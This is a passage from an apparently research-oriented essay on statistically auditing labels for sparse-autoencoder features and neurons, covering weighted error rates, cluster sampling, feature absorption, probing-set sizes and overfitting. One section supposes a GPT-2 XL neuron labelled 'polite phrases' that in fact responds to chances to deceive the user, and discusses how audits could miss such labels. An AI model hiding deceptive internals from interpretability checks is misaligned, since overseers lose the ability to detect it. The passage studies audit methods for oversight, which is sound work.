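Smith and colleagues faced this problem when they compared types of SAE. They imagined a dictionary in which nearly all the features detect particular pairs of tokens, while a few dense, unreadable ones handle the rest of the reconstruction of the activations. Its labels would have an excellent average score but explain little of what goes on in the model. They therefore weighted each score by how often the feature fires. The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages fell for nearly all the SAEs as more features were active at once.

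In an audit, the auditor can give each label an importance mᵢ, such as its feature's firing frequency or the number of people who look it up, and draw labels with probability qᵢ = mᵢ/Σm. If each draw is made from the full list, so that a label can come up twice, the plain share of wrong verdicts estimates

p_m = Σ mᵢxᵢ / Σ mᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With firing frequency as the importance, p_m is the share of firings that carry a wrong label, whereas p is the share of labels that are wrong.

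p and p_m can differ widely. In another invented example, 99% of the features in a dictionary fire rarely, and 2% of their labels are wrong. The other 1% of features produce 40% of all firings, and 60% of their labels are wrong. Then 2.6% of all labels are wrong (p), but features with wrong labels produce 25% of all firings (p_m). Both figures are correct, so anyone reporting an "error rate" has to say which one they mean.

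The auditor can also estimate the ordinary p from the same draw by giving each verdict an inverse-probability weight:

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ xᵢ/(N · qᵢ)

Label i comes up with probability qᵢ on each draw and then contributes xᵢ/(N · qᵢ), so on average it contributes xᵢ/N, exactly its share of p. The correction removes the bias but has a price. In the example, 160 of the 400 checks would go to the frequent 1% of features, which have little effect on p, and the variance would be about 28% higher than for a simple random sample. A very rare feature can also distort the estimate. If its chance of selection is a hundredth of the average, its weight is 100, and one such label, if wrong, adds 25 points to p̂ in a sample of 400. The usual remedy is to set a minimum probability for every label. (Drawing inputs with unequal probabilities is a separate technique that belongs with the question of how many inputs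 to test.)

### Ten dangerous labels among 307,200

Suppose that 10 of the labels in GPT-2 XL hide something dangerous. One of them might say "polite phrases" for a neuron that in fact responds to chances to deceive the user. These ten add 0.003 percentage points to p, which no audit would notice. The chance that a random sample of n labels contains at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − n/N)¹⁰

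Checking 400 labels gives a 1.3% chance of finding at least one dangerous label, and checking 3,000 gives a 9% chance. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check about 26% of all the labels, or roughly 79,500. If only one label were dangerous, the auditor would need to check 95% of them.

Even if all 3,000 labels turned out to be right, about 300 wrong ones could remain among the rest. Stratifying by frequency or layer doesn't change this unless the dangerous labels are concentrated in one stratum.

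This is a problem for a plan sometimes called "enumerative safety", in which researchers would use SAEs to list every feature of a model and show that none is dangerous. In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks wrote that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs as a step towards this plan, which requires interpretability that is both exhaustive and highly accurate. He agreed that SAEs have fallen short of that standard, but doubted that the standard matters much, because he expects that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate kind should already be useful.

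The plan fails if even one dangerous feature has a harmless label, and a sampled audit can't rule that out. Checking all 307,200 labels would rule it out for the features on the list, but would not reveal features missing from the list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that a single training run can miss some interpretable features.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, makes a similar point about rare inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls random sampling "extremely slow" for estimating the probability that a model produces a catastrophic output when catastrophes are rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding the combined probability by sampling whole outputs would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone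 who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately and multiply, using about 3 million. A label audit is smaller, since 307,200 checks would cover the whole list, but knowledge of the structure can still replace many random draws.

### Checking the likely culprits, then the rest

Suppose the auditor can pick out 3,072 labels, 1% of the total, that include 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. Checking them all takes about as much work as checking the random sample of 3,000, but the auditor finds those eight dangerous labels, while the random sample would probably contain none.

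Selecting the subset by the neurons' behaviour would be better than searching their labels for words like "deception" or "weapon", because the labels may be wrong. A keyword search would miss a deception-related neuron mislabeled "polite phrases". The auditor could, for example, run the model on texts that involve deception and list the neurons that fire unusually strongly, regardless of their labels.

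Even a selection rule that performs well overall can miss a particular kind of feature. In the Boltz-1 study, testing only the stable features cut the work per success by a factor of 4.4. But the rule missed four of the five successes that responded to functional sites in proteins, such as places where zinc binds. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that stability should not be a hard rule for excluding features. A much simpler measure, the share of a feature's firings that fall on its most common amino acid, would have kept four of the five. The researchers thought of this measure only after seeing results on the same features, so it needs testing on new ones.

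Lawyers use the elusion test to check what a selection rule has missed. In a large lawsuit, a search or a trained classifier may set aside millions of documents as irrelevant. Reviewers then draw a random sample from the discarded pile and count the relevant documents in it to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of the whole pile that is relevant. Similarly, an auditor would check all 3,072 selected labels and then draw a random sample from the other 304,128.

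The elusion test is good at exposing a careless search but much weaker as proof that a search was thorough. If 1% of the discarded labels were dangerous, a sample of 300 would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. If just two of the discarded labels were dangerous, a sample of 3,000 would have only a 2% chance of including either.

A search can also miss most of the dangerous labels and still have a low elusion rate, because the discarded pile is so large. If the auditor finds 8 dangerous labels in the selected set and none in a sample of 3,000 from the rest, the 95% upper limit on the elusion rate is 0.1%. But 0.1% of the pile is about 304 labels, so the search may have caught as few as 8 out of 312. To show with 95% confidence that the search missed no more than two, the auditor would have to check about 63% of the pile, or some 192,000 labels, without finding a dangerous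 one.

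## What changes when neurons share structure?

Many labels in a large collection describe related neurons or features, such as two features that respond to almost the same text or divide one concept between them. A simple random sample of labels still gives a valid estimate of p, because the margin of error comes only from the random draw. But these relationships matter if an auditor draws labels in groups, wants an error rate for concepts instead of features, or needs several labels to be right at once. They also make individual labels harder to check, since a label can fit closely related features equally well.

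### How features come to be related

The simplest related features are near-duplicates. Researchers usually find them by computing the cosine similarity between features' directions in the SAE's decoder. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones have a similarity of 0. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 SAEs and called two features redundant if their similarity was at least 0.7, a looser threshold than the 0.9 used in *Beyond Redundancy* (2025). They ranked features by dominance, the share of an input's total activation that a feature supplies on average. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

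An SAE can also split one concept into several features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found two features for the initial letter L in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, one for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and one for tokens starting with a capital. Splitting depends on the size of the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) illustrates this with cats and dogs. A dictionary with one feature learns a blend of "pet", "cat" and "dog". With two features, neither fires on both animals. With three, a general "pet" feature appears alongside the specific ones.

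In absorption, a general feature stops firing on some of its own examples because a more specific feature covers them. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Because it fired about five times as strongly as the general feature, it contributed about as much first-letter information as the general feature normally did. Removing the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to spell the word, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers took out the first-letter component beforehand.

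The pressure to keep few features active causes absorption. Representing "short" with separate features for the word and its first letter takes two active features, while folding the letter into the word's feature takes one and reconstructs the activation equally well. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four exactly if they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the more general feature failed to activate in cases where the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

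Other features fire together because they jointly represent one thing. In many language models, a few unusually large values, called massive activations, cause most of the variation in a layer's activations to lie along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained on ten models each used between 38 and 106 features to reconstruct that direction. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features active on tokens with massive activations pointed at least partly along it. A checker who looks at one of these features sees only part of what they jointly represent. Concepts can also be spread over ordinary neurons, which may be why Huang and colleagues found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that could change the model's answer on any of their tasks.

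Image models also have families of neurons related by geometry. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. The label "curves" is too broad for any one of them, and an explainer that omits the angle will probably make the same mistake for the whole family.

### Mistakes that come from the explainer

Labels can also share errors because one explainer wrote them all from one prompt. If the prompt shows only the strongest activations, the explainer may write labels that are too narrow, even for unrelated features. Such errors raise p throughout the collection. They don't make labels within a family more alike than labels from different families, so they don't add to the precision lost when sampling by family.

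Near-duplicate features tend to have similar top excerpts, so an explainer that mislabels one will probably mislabel the other. To see how much these shared errors depend on the explainer, the auditor can have a second model label the same features and give both sets of labels to the same checker. Errors that remain in the same families of features are more likely to come from the features or the excerpts.

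Swapping the models' roles gives a rougher answer because it changes the explainer and the scorer together. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two language models took turns writing labels and scoring them. The score was the AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random firing excerpt above a random silent one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the 100 features whose removal most damaged GPT-2, the average was 0.47 with one arrangement and 0.67 with the other, a difference that could come from either change or both. Zhang and Wang tested every pairing of two explainers with two scorers on six SAEs. Dominant features still had worse labels on average, so that weakness doesn't seem to come from a single explainer.

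### Deciding which features belong together

To sample families, the auditor needs to assign each feature to exactly one family. Grouping features by decoder direction is convenient because it requires only the SAE's weights. *C²R* notes that redundant features usually have similar directions, while distinct ones are nearly perpendicular. But a label describes when a feature fires, and features with similar directions may fire on different inputs.

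Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire in proportion, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. Mismatches also occur in practice. Among the pairs with similar directions that Zhang and Wang examined, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, and in another 15.3% one feature fired mostly where the other also fired.

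Two features in an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M had a direction similarity of 0.74. One fired 316 times, on "the", and the other fired 57 times, on possessives such as "whose". They fired together only 7 times. Artificially activating either feature still had nearly the same effect on the model's output. Anyone using the features to edit the model might treat them as one, but they need different labels.

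Grouping by firing has the opposite weakness. Suvorikova and colleagues model a feature that splits into parts, each copying the original on its own share of the inputs. The similarity between a part's activations and the original's is the square root of the part's share of the original's squared activation. With four equal parts, each part's similarity to the original is only 0.5, and the similarity between any two parts is zero, so a threshold of 0.7 would separate all the pieces of one concept.

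Chains of similar directions are another problem. Directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so if A is that close to B and B is that close to C, A and C may be perpendicular. The auditor has to choose a clustering rule that settles such cases before seeing any verdicts. A poor choice of families affects the margin and the meaning of "error per concept", though it doesn't bias a random draw of equal-sized families.

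### What it costs to audit whole families

Checking labels for related neurons together saves time, because the checker can reuse excerpts and has to learn an unfamiliar subject only once. However, a second label from the same family provides less new information about p than a label from elsewhere.

Suppose every family has m labels, and the auditor draws k families at random and checks all their labels. Let ρ be the correlation between verdicts within a family, that is, the average of (xᵢ − p)(xⱼ − p) over pairs of relatives, divided by p(1 − p). It is 1 if every family is entirely right or entirely wrong, and about 0 if relatives are no more alike than strangers. The error rate of one randomly drawn family has variance

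(1/m²) · [m · p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) · ρ · p(1 − p)]

The first term comes from the m labels and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Averaging over k families divides the variance by k, apart from a small finite-population correction, which gives

Var(p̂) = (p(1 − p)/(km)) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for a simple random sample of km labels, so the second factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. For 20 families of 20 with ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. The 400 checks give about as much precision as 60 randomly sampled ones. The margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to 13 in the worst case, p = 50%, and from 2.5 points to about 6.5 when p is near 7%.

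Sampling whole layers is worse because layers are so large. If the error rates of GPT-2 XL's layers varied around 7% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, ρ would be only about 0.01, but with 6,400 labels in a layer, the design effect would be about 65. An auditor who checked every label in three random layers, 19,200 in all, would estimate p about as precisely as one who checked 300 labels drawn at random from the whole network.

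Checking only some of each family is often a better bargain. Suppose preparing a family takes 30 minutes and each label then takes 3, so that 20 complete families of 20 take 30 hours. With ρ = 0.3, the same 30 hours would pay for any of these plans:

| Plan | Labels checked | Worth in random labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 labels from each of 20 families | 400 | about 60 |
| 5 labels from each of 40 families | 200 | about 91 |
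| 1 label from each of about 55 families | 55 | 55 |

If preparing a family takes C units of work and checking a label takes c, the best number of labels to check per family is √((C/c) · (1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 4.8 here.

### Estimating the correlation and the margin

The auditor can estimate ρ from the verdicts by comparing how much the error rate varies between families and within them. Write p̂_f for the error rate in family f, and calculate

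B = m · Σ(p̂_f − p̂)²/(k − 1)

W = m · Σ p̂_f(1 − p̂_f)/(k(m − 1))

ρ̂ = (B − W)/(B + (m − 1)W)

If relatives are no more alike than strangers, B and W are about equal and ρ̂ is near zero.

Suppose the 28 wrong labels in the invented audit had come from 20 families of 20, with 11, 7, 5, 3, 1 and 1 errors in six families and none in the other 14. Then B is 0.439, W is 0.047, and ρ̂ is 0.30. Leaving out the family with 11 errors lowers the estimate to 0.18, so 20 families aren't enough to estimate ρ precisely. A small pilot may not help much either. If the auditor checked two labels from each of 50 families, with p at 7% and ρ at 0.3, only about one pair would contain two wrong labels.

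The auditor can get a margin without estimating ρ by using a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 20 families at random from the 20 in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the verdicts in each chosen family together, and compute the overall share of wrong labels.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

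For the invented counts, the interval runs from about 1.5% to 14%. Resampling the 400 labels separately would give about 4.5% to 9.5%, because it treats labels from the same family as independent. Even the wider interval may be too narrow with only 20 families, and with five or six it would be hard to trust at all.

The bootstrap fails if the sample contains no errors, because every resample is then error-free too. The auditor can instead treat each family as a single observation. If 20 randomly drawn families contain no errors, the exact 95% upper limit on the share of families with any error is 13.9%. With families of equal size, p can't exceed that share, so the limit applies to p as well. For 400 error-free labels drawn individually, the limit was 0.75%.

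The same reasoning applies to comparisons between SAE dictionaries. Five SAEs form ten pairs, but each SAE appears in four of them, so the ten results aren't independent. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats such pairwise statistics as dependent for this reason.

### Errors per feature and errors per concept

With near-duplicates and splits, the error rate also depends on whether the audit counts features or concepts. Consider a hypothetical dictionary of 10,000 features. One concept accounts for 500 of them, and all 500 carry the same wrong label. The other 9,500 features each have their own concept, and 2% of their labels, or 190, are wrong. The error rate per feature is 690/10,000, or 6.9%, but the error rate per concept is 191/9,501, or 2.0%. If the label on the 500 had been right, the rate per feature would have fallen to 1.9%, while the rate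 per concept would still have been 2.0% after rounding.

The rate per feature, p, suits a reader who looks up features at random. The rate per concept better shows how many different concepts the explainer can label correctly, though it depends on how the auditor groups features into families.

An auditor with a simple random sample can estimate both. Let sᵢ be the number of features in label i's family, counted in the whole dictionary. The error rate per concept is estimated by

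Σ(xᵢ/sᵢ) / Σ(1/sᵢ)

with both sums over the sample. Larger families are likelier to appear, and the weights undo this. If only some of a family's labels are wrong, the formula counts the family as that fraction of an error. In the example, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 labels from the large family, which together would count as only 20/500 of a concept.

With a different draw, the auditor needs different weights:

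| How the auditor draws | Error per feature | Error per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Labels at random | plain share of wrong labels | weight each verdict by 1/s |
| Families with equal chance, all labels checked | wrong labels divided by labels checked | average of the families' error rates |
| Families with equal chance, one random label from each | weight each verdict by s | plain share of wrong labels |

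The same raw share can therefore estimate either rate, and anyone who publishes it has to say how they drew the labels.

Neither rate weights features by how much they are used. In the median SAE that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten features that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of all activation. They also tested labels by having a language model use each one to rank three excerpts by how strongly the feature fired on them. The model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but the dominant features also have the most near-duplicates, so counting each concept once would give less weight to the most active features, whose labels are slightly worse.

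### Conclusions that rest on several labels

An explanation of how a model performs a task may depend on ten labels at once. At an error rate of 7%, the chance that all ten are right is 0.48 if errors are independent and 0.93 if they always occur together. It can also be as low as 0.30, because the chance that at least one label is wrong can't exceed the sum of the ten separate chances, which is 0.70. The minimum occurs when no group of ten contains more than one error. Absorption could produce something close to this. Suppose that in 70% of families of ten, the general feature has gaps and a wrong label while the nine specific features have correct ones. If the other families had no errors, the error rate would be 7%, but only 30% of families would have all ten labels right.

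A moderate positive correlation gives a result between those for independent and perfectly correlated errors. In one standard model, each family has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With a mean error rate p of 7% and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the chance that ten labels from one family are all correct is about 0.73.

Sampling error lowers the guaranteed minimum further. In the invented audit, the one-sided upper limit on the error rate was 9.5%. At that rate, the guaranteed minimum is only 1 − 10 × 0.095, or 5%, for ten labels and zero for eleven.

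If people will use the labels in groups, the auditor can sample the groups directly. The auditor lists the explanations that researchers have built from the labels, draws some at random, and counts an explanation as faulty if any of its labels is wrong. If 59 sampled explanations have no faults, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the explanations on the list are faulty. At ten labels each, this takes up to 590 checks, but it requires no assumption about how the errors are related.

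### Telling a feature from its relatives

Chanin and colleagues found two features for words starting with L. The label "words starting with L" would fit both but is too broad for either. As with the label "year 2000 and 2001", a test using random excerpts on which the feature is inactive would rarely reveal this.

The checker can look for such cases by choosing text on which a similar feature fires and the labelled one doesn't. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* did this with up to 50 excerpts per feature, judging similarity by decoder direction. Against random silent excerpts, its labels had average AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.83 for random features from eight models. Against the harder excerpts, the averages fell to between 0.64 and 0.71. They fell by similar amounts when the two language models swapped roles. The labels therefore seem to partly describe a group of similar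 features rather than the particular one.

An audit that sets a minimum for recall can underestimate recall if it oversamples the harder excerpts. Suppose a label applies wherever its feature fires, 100 times per million excerpts, and also wherever a rare related feature fires, 10 times per million. Recall on ordinary text is 100/110, or 0.91, but it would appear to be 0.5 in a test with 50 excerpts of each kind. The checker can weight each kind of excerpt by how common it is, or report the harder test separately.

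*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of tokens beginning with S and misses the rest because other features have absorbed them. The label has a recall of 0.95 and would pass almost any minimum. But if the checker took its excerpts where the feature doesn't fire from those other features, the same label would look badly wrong. The label probably deserves to pass, with a note that it has exceptions. Someone using a feature like this to detect a rare and dangerous behaviour might need to know exactly what the exceptions are.

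Measured rates of absorption may understate how often it occurs. Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if the main features did not activate at all and one other feature had a much larger effect than the rest, so they missed cases where the main features were only weakened. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a mean absorption score alongside full absorption and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

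Choosing related features by direction alone will also miss some, because features with unrelated directions can fire on the same text, as Suvorikova and colleagues showed. The checker should therefore also look for features with similar labels or similar top excerpts.

### When another training run finds other features

SAEs trained on the same model can find different features, which may make families harder to define. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two SAEs for Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed shared 42% of their features. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. SAEs with larger dictionaries had less in common.

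Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs for Gemma 2 2B matched a reference trained on 500 million tokens more closely when they were trained on more data. For one type of SAE, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction quality approached the reference much sooner, so an SAE can seem fully trained while its features are still changing. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* gives an extreme case, in which reconstruction appeared to have converged but the match between SAEs was within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would produce.

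Pairing each feature with its best available counterpart can hide differences between the two. Ghosh and colleagues describe a moderately aligned pair in which one feature's label includes medical topics such as cancer and the other's includes mathematical expressions and code. Copying labels from one dictionary to another through such pairs would create new errors, even if every original label were right.

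Important features can also fail to recur across runs. In five models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Most of the important features were fragments of the single dominant direction. When the researchers removed that direction before training, at least 73% of the top features recurred in each affected model.

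A feature that doesn't recur can still have a correct label, since the audit tests only whether the label predicts when that feature fires. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that labels for stable and unstable features describe different things. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, and GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. Removing unstable features also damaged reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to allow for their lower firing rate. A dictionary could therefore have a low p partly because it contains many correct labels for word fragments that hardly affect the model.

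### Is the single neuron the right unit?

There is a good case for auditing units larger than individual features. Unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, so labels for the region might still apply after retraining when labels for individual features don't. Larger units would also suit the massive-activation features, which make little sense separately.

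Correct labels for individual features can also produce a misleading explanation. Zhang and Wang imagine an SAE that splits "colour" into several features, each firing in a different context, such as text with gendered language. Each label could be accurate, but a researcher who traces the model's answer to one of these features might conclude that gender mattered when the model was using only the colour.

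Larger units are difficult to use because there is no agreed list of them. Their number and boundaries depend on the similarity measure and the threshold, so two auditors could agree on every verdict and still report different error rates for the same labels. The lists of neurons and of features in a finished SAE are fixed. Published labels are also attached to these individual units, so a reader who looks up feature 6510 will see its label, not a description of its family.

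It therefore makes sense to sample individual labels and record each label's family under a rule fixed in advance. The same verdicts then give an error rate per feature and another per concept. If someone later proposes a better way to group the features, the auditor can recompute the rate per concept without rechecking any labels.

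## How many inputs does it take to judge one label?

The margin of error for 400 labels doesn't account for the second sample in an audit, the inputs on which the checker tests each label. With too few inputs, some good labels fail and some poor ones pass by chance.

### How far the measured fit can be from the true fit

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived bounds on this error. They write f(x) for the neuron's activation on an input x and c(x) for how strongly the labelled concept is present, from 0 to 1. Most of their formulas round both to 0 or 1, where 1 means that the neuron fires or the label applies. The similarity sim(f, c) can be any measure of agreement between the two, such as precision or recall, over all the inputs the neuron might receive. The checker can only estimate it from the probing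 set.

The simplest case is accuracy, the share of inputs on which f and c agree. Each input is then a yes-or-no trial, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, just as it did to the number of labels. With n independent inputs, the estimate is within

r = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ.

Precision is accuracy restricted to the inputs on which the neuron fires, so the same formula holds with n as the number of those inputs. For recall, n is the number of inputs to which the label applies, and for intersection over union (IoU), it is the number of inputs on which the neuron fires or the label applies. The AUROC here is the chance that a random input with the concept activates the neuron more than a random input without it does. Its bound replaces n with ρ(1 − ρ)n, where ρ is the share of inputs that contain the concept.

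The table applies these formulas to two cases that Yan and colleagues simulated. It gives the number of random inputs needed for a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. In both cases the neuron fires on 5% of inputs.

| Measure | Inputs that count | Concept in 5% of inputs | Concept in 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all | 185 | 185 |
| Precision | neuron fires | 3,700 | 3,700 |
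| IoU | neuron fires or label applies | 2,600 | 3,700 |
| Recall | label applies | 3,700 | 185,000 |
| AUROC | all, scaled by ρ(1 − ρ) | 3,900 | 185,000 |

For each case, the researchers generated 1,000 random datasets at each size and recorded the error that only 5% of them exceeded. Accuracy converged fastest in both cases. For the common concept, AUROC came next, and the other three were about equal. For the rare concept, recall and AUROC had much larger errors than precision and IoU, as the formulas predict.

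A measure that converges quickly can still be useless. In the rare case, the concept has an accuracy of 95.1%, but a label that never applied to anything would have 95.0%, because the neuron is silent on that share of inputs. Precision converges quickly there partly because it is only 0.018. Nearly every input that makes the neuron fire lacks the concept, so the estimate varies little from sample to sample.

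Some measures, including correlation, have no simple formula for the error. Yan and colleagues tested several of these on simulated data and on an image classifier, and in most cases the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as Hoeffding's bound does.

### Why recall costs more than precision

To estimate a label's precision within 10 points at 95% confidence, the checker needs 185 excerpts on which the neuron fires (ln(40)/(2 × 0.1²), rounded up). If the neuron fires on one excerpt in 1,000, finding them takes about 185,000 random excerpts. A computer can run the model on all of these and pick out the ones that activate the neuron, so the checker has to read only 185.

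Recall has no such shortcut, because someone has to judge an excerpt to know whether the label applies to it. If the label applies to one excerpt in 1,000, finding 185 of them means judging about 185,000 excerpts.

Using the neuron's activations helps, but the checker still has to read thousands of excerpts to establish high recall. Suppose the checker already knows that precision is 0.8. Then 0.08% of all excerpts both activate the neuron and fit the label, and recall depends on how often the label also fits silent excerpts. If the checker reads 1,000 random silent excerpts and the label fits none, by the rule of three it could still fit up to 0.3% of all silent excerpts. Recall could then be as low as 0.08/(0.08 + 0.3), or 0.21. To show that recall is at least 0.7, the checker would have to read about 8,700 silent excerpts without finding one that fits.

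Huang and colleagues avoided this search by having a language model write text to fit each label. They therefore measured recall on generated text, which may differ from recall on ordinary text.

A clear-cut label needs far fewer inputs than a borderline one. If the pass mark is a precision of 0.7 and the label fits nine firing excerpts out of nine, the checker can pass it with 95% confidence, because a label with a precision of 0.7 would fit all nine only 4% of the time. A label with a true precision of 0.95 would pass this short test 63% of the time. Labels that miss once or twice need a longer test. The checker has to plan the longer test in advance, for the same reason that an auditor can't keep adding labels until the result looks good.

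### When the inputs are not independent

These bounds assume independent draws from the distribution of interest. Yan and colleagues call this a mild assumption that most existing methods satisfy, but their experiments use images. In text, excerpts from the same document resemble each other. For example, a neuron that responds to a surname may fire dozens of times in one news article. Web text also contains many copies of the same page.

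Suppose the checker takes ten firing excerpts from each document, and verdicts from the same document have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect, from the same formula used for sampling whole families of labels, is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 185 excerpts give as much information as 50 independent ones. The checker would need about 685 excerpts to match 185 independent ones.

The checker can avoid this problem with the design-based argument that justified the draw of labels. The checker fixes a collection of text, lists every excerpt in it that activates the neuron, and draws from the list at random. The bound then holds for precision on that collection, however many duplicates it contains. Extending the result to other text requires assuming that it is similar. The first 185 firing excerpts that the software finds are not a random draw, and they may come from only a handful of documents.

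### Why the test needs fresh inputs

Yan and colleagues describe labelling a neuron as roughly the inverse of machine learning. In training, an algorithm starts with a fixed concept, such as "cat", and searches for a network that detects it, whereas in labelling it starts with a fixed neuron and searches for a concept that matches it. Either search can overfit, meaning that it finds something that fits the available data by luck.

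Suppose an explainer has 1,000 candidate labels for a neuron, all with a true precision of 0.5, and tests them on the same 20 firing excerpts. Each label has about a 0.6% chance of fitting at least 16 of the 20. If the labels' results are independent, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one does. The explainer will then choose a label with a measured precision of 0.8 or higher.

To allow for this, Yan and colleagues require the bound to hold for every candidate at once. Let C be the set of candidates and |C| their number. If each candidate has at most a δ/|C| chance of being misjudged by more than the margin, the chance that any of them is misjudged can't exceed δ. For precision with margin ε, the number of firing inputs is therefore

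n = ln(2|C|/δ) / (2ε²)

With 1,000 candidates, a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, this comes to 530 inputs, compared with 185 for a single label. The same bound implies that the chosen label's true fit is at most 2ε below the best candidate's, because the chosen label's measured fit may be too high by up to ε and the best candidate's too low by up to ε. When the researchers simulated a choice among 1,000 concepts, this shortfall also shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

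The formula requires a finite list of candidate labels, which many methods for image models have. A language model doesn't choose from a list, but its possible labels are still finite if their length is limited. For example, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings. The formula gives about 4,800 firing inputs for that many candidates, because it uses only the logarithm of their number.

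If the checker draws fresh test excerpts after the explainer has finished its label, luck on the old data can't affect the new test, and 185 excerpts are enough again. The excerpts stay fresh only as long as nobody uses them to choose a label. If a pipeline writes five labels, scores them all on the test excerpts and keeps the best, the requirement rises to 265. The checker should also remove test excerpts that duplicate ones the explainer saw, because those aren't fresh.

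### Sets of possible labels

A neuron's label may also change if the explainer sees different data. To measure this, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap:

1. Resample the probing set with replacement, usually 100 times.
2. Run the labelling method on each resample and record the concept it chooses.
3. List the concepts in order of how often they won, and keep adding them to a set until it accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

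The result is a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The researchers applied this to two methods for labelling image models. NetDissect compares activations with human-annotated images, and CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text. With CLIP-Dissect, the most frequent concept was the label in 67% of runs on average for a ResNet-50 classifier and 51% for a vision transformer. With NetDissect, the figure was 91% for the transformer but only 28% for a third network, ConvNeXt, where covering 90% of the runs took about seven concepts on average.

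These sets are guaranteed to contain the right concept with at least a certain probability, provided that the concept is on the candidate list and fits the neuron better than every other candidate by some minimum amount. The proof also treats the runs as independent trials, though all the resamples come from one probing set. If that set contains no pythons, no resample will either, and "python" can't win any run. The sets are therefore more convincing as a measure of how stable a label is than as evidence that it is right.

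They also require little extra computation for methods that choose from a list. The computer needs to calculate the activations only once, so 100 runs of CLIP-Dissect added about 30% to the running time. With a language model as explainer, every run would need a new label, and the total computation would be closer to 100 times that of a single run.

### Choosing the inputs that matter most

When a concept is rare, most random inputs provide almost no evidence about whether the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Beyond Top Activations*, where they measured the correlation between neurons' activations and the presence of the labelled concept in images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether the concept was present. Judging a full set of 50,000 images would cost about $600 per label. A random sample is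 cheaper, but if the concept appears in one image in 1,000, a sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing no examples of it.

The researchers used importance sampling, which draws the most informative images more often. Ideally, they would draw image x with probability proportional to |a(x) · c(x)|, where a is the neuron's activation and c is the presence of the concept, each expressed as standard deviations from its average. Images of a rare concept that strongly activate the neuron would be drawn most often. But c is unknown until the workers judge the images, so the researchers replaced it with a guess from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase. They then mixed in a uniform draw with a weight of 20%.

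Each image then gets an inverse-probability weight, as labels drawn with unequal chances do. The weight is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the image's chance in a uniform draw and q(x) is its actual chance. Because a fifth of the draws are uniform, no weight can exceed 5, so no single image can dominate the result. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, applies the weights in stages. It estimates the concept's mean and standard deviation, uses these to standardise the judgements, and then averages the weighted products of activation and judgement.

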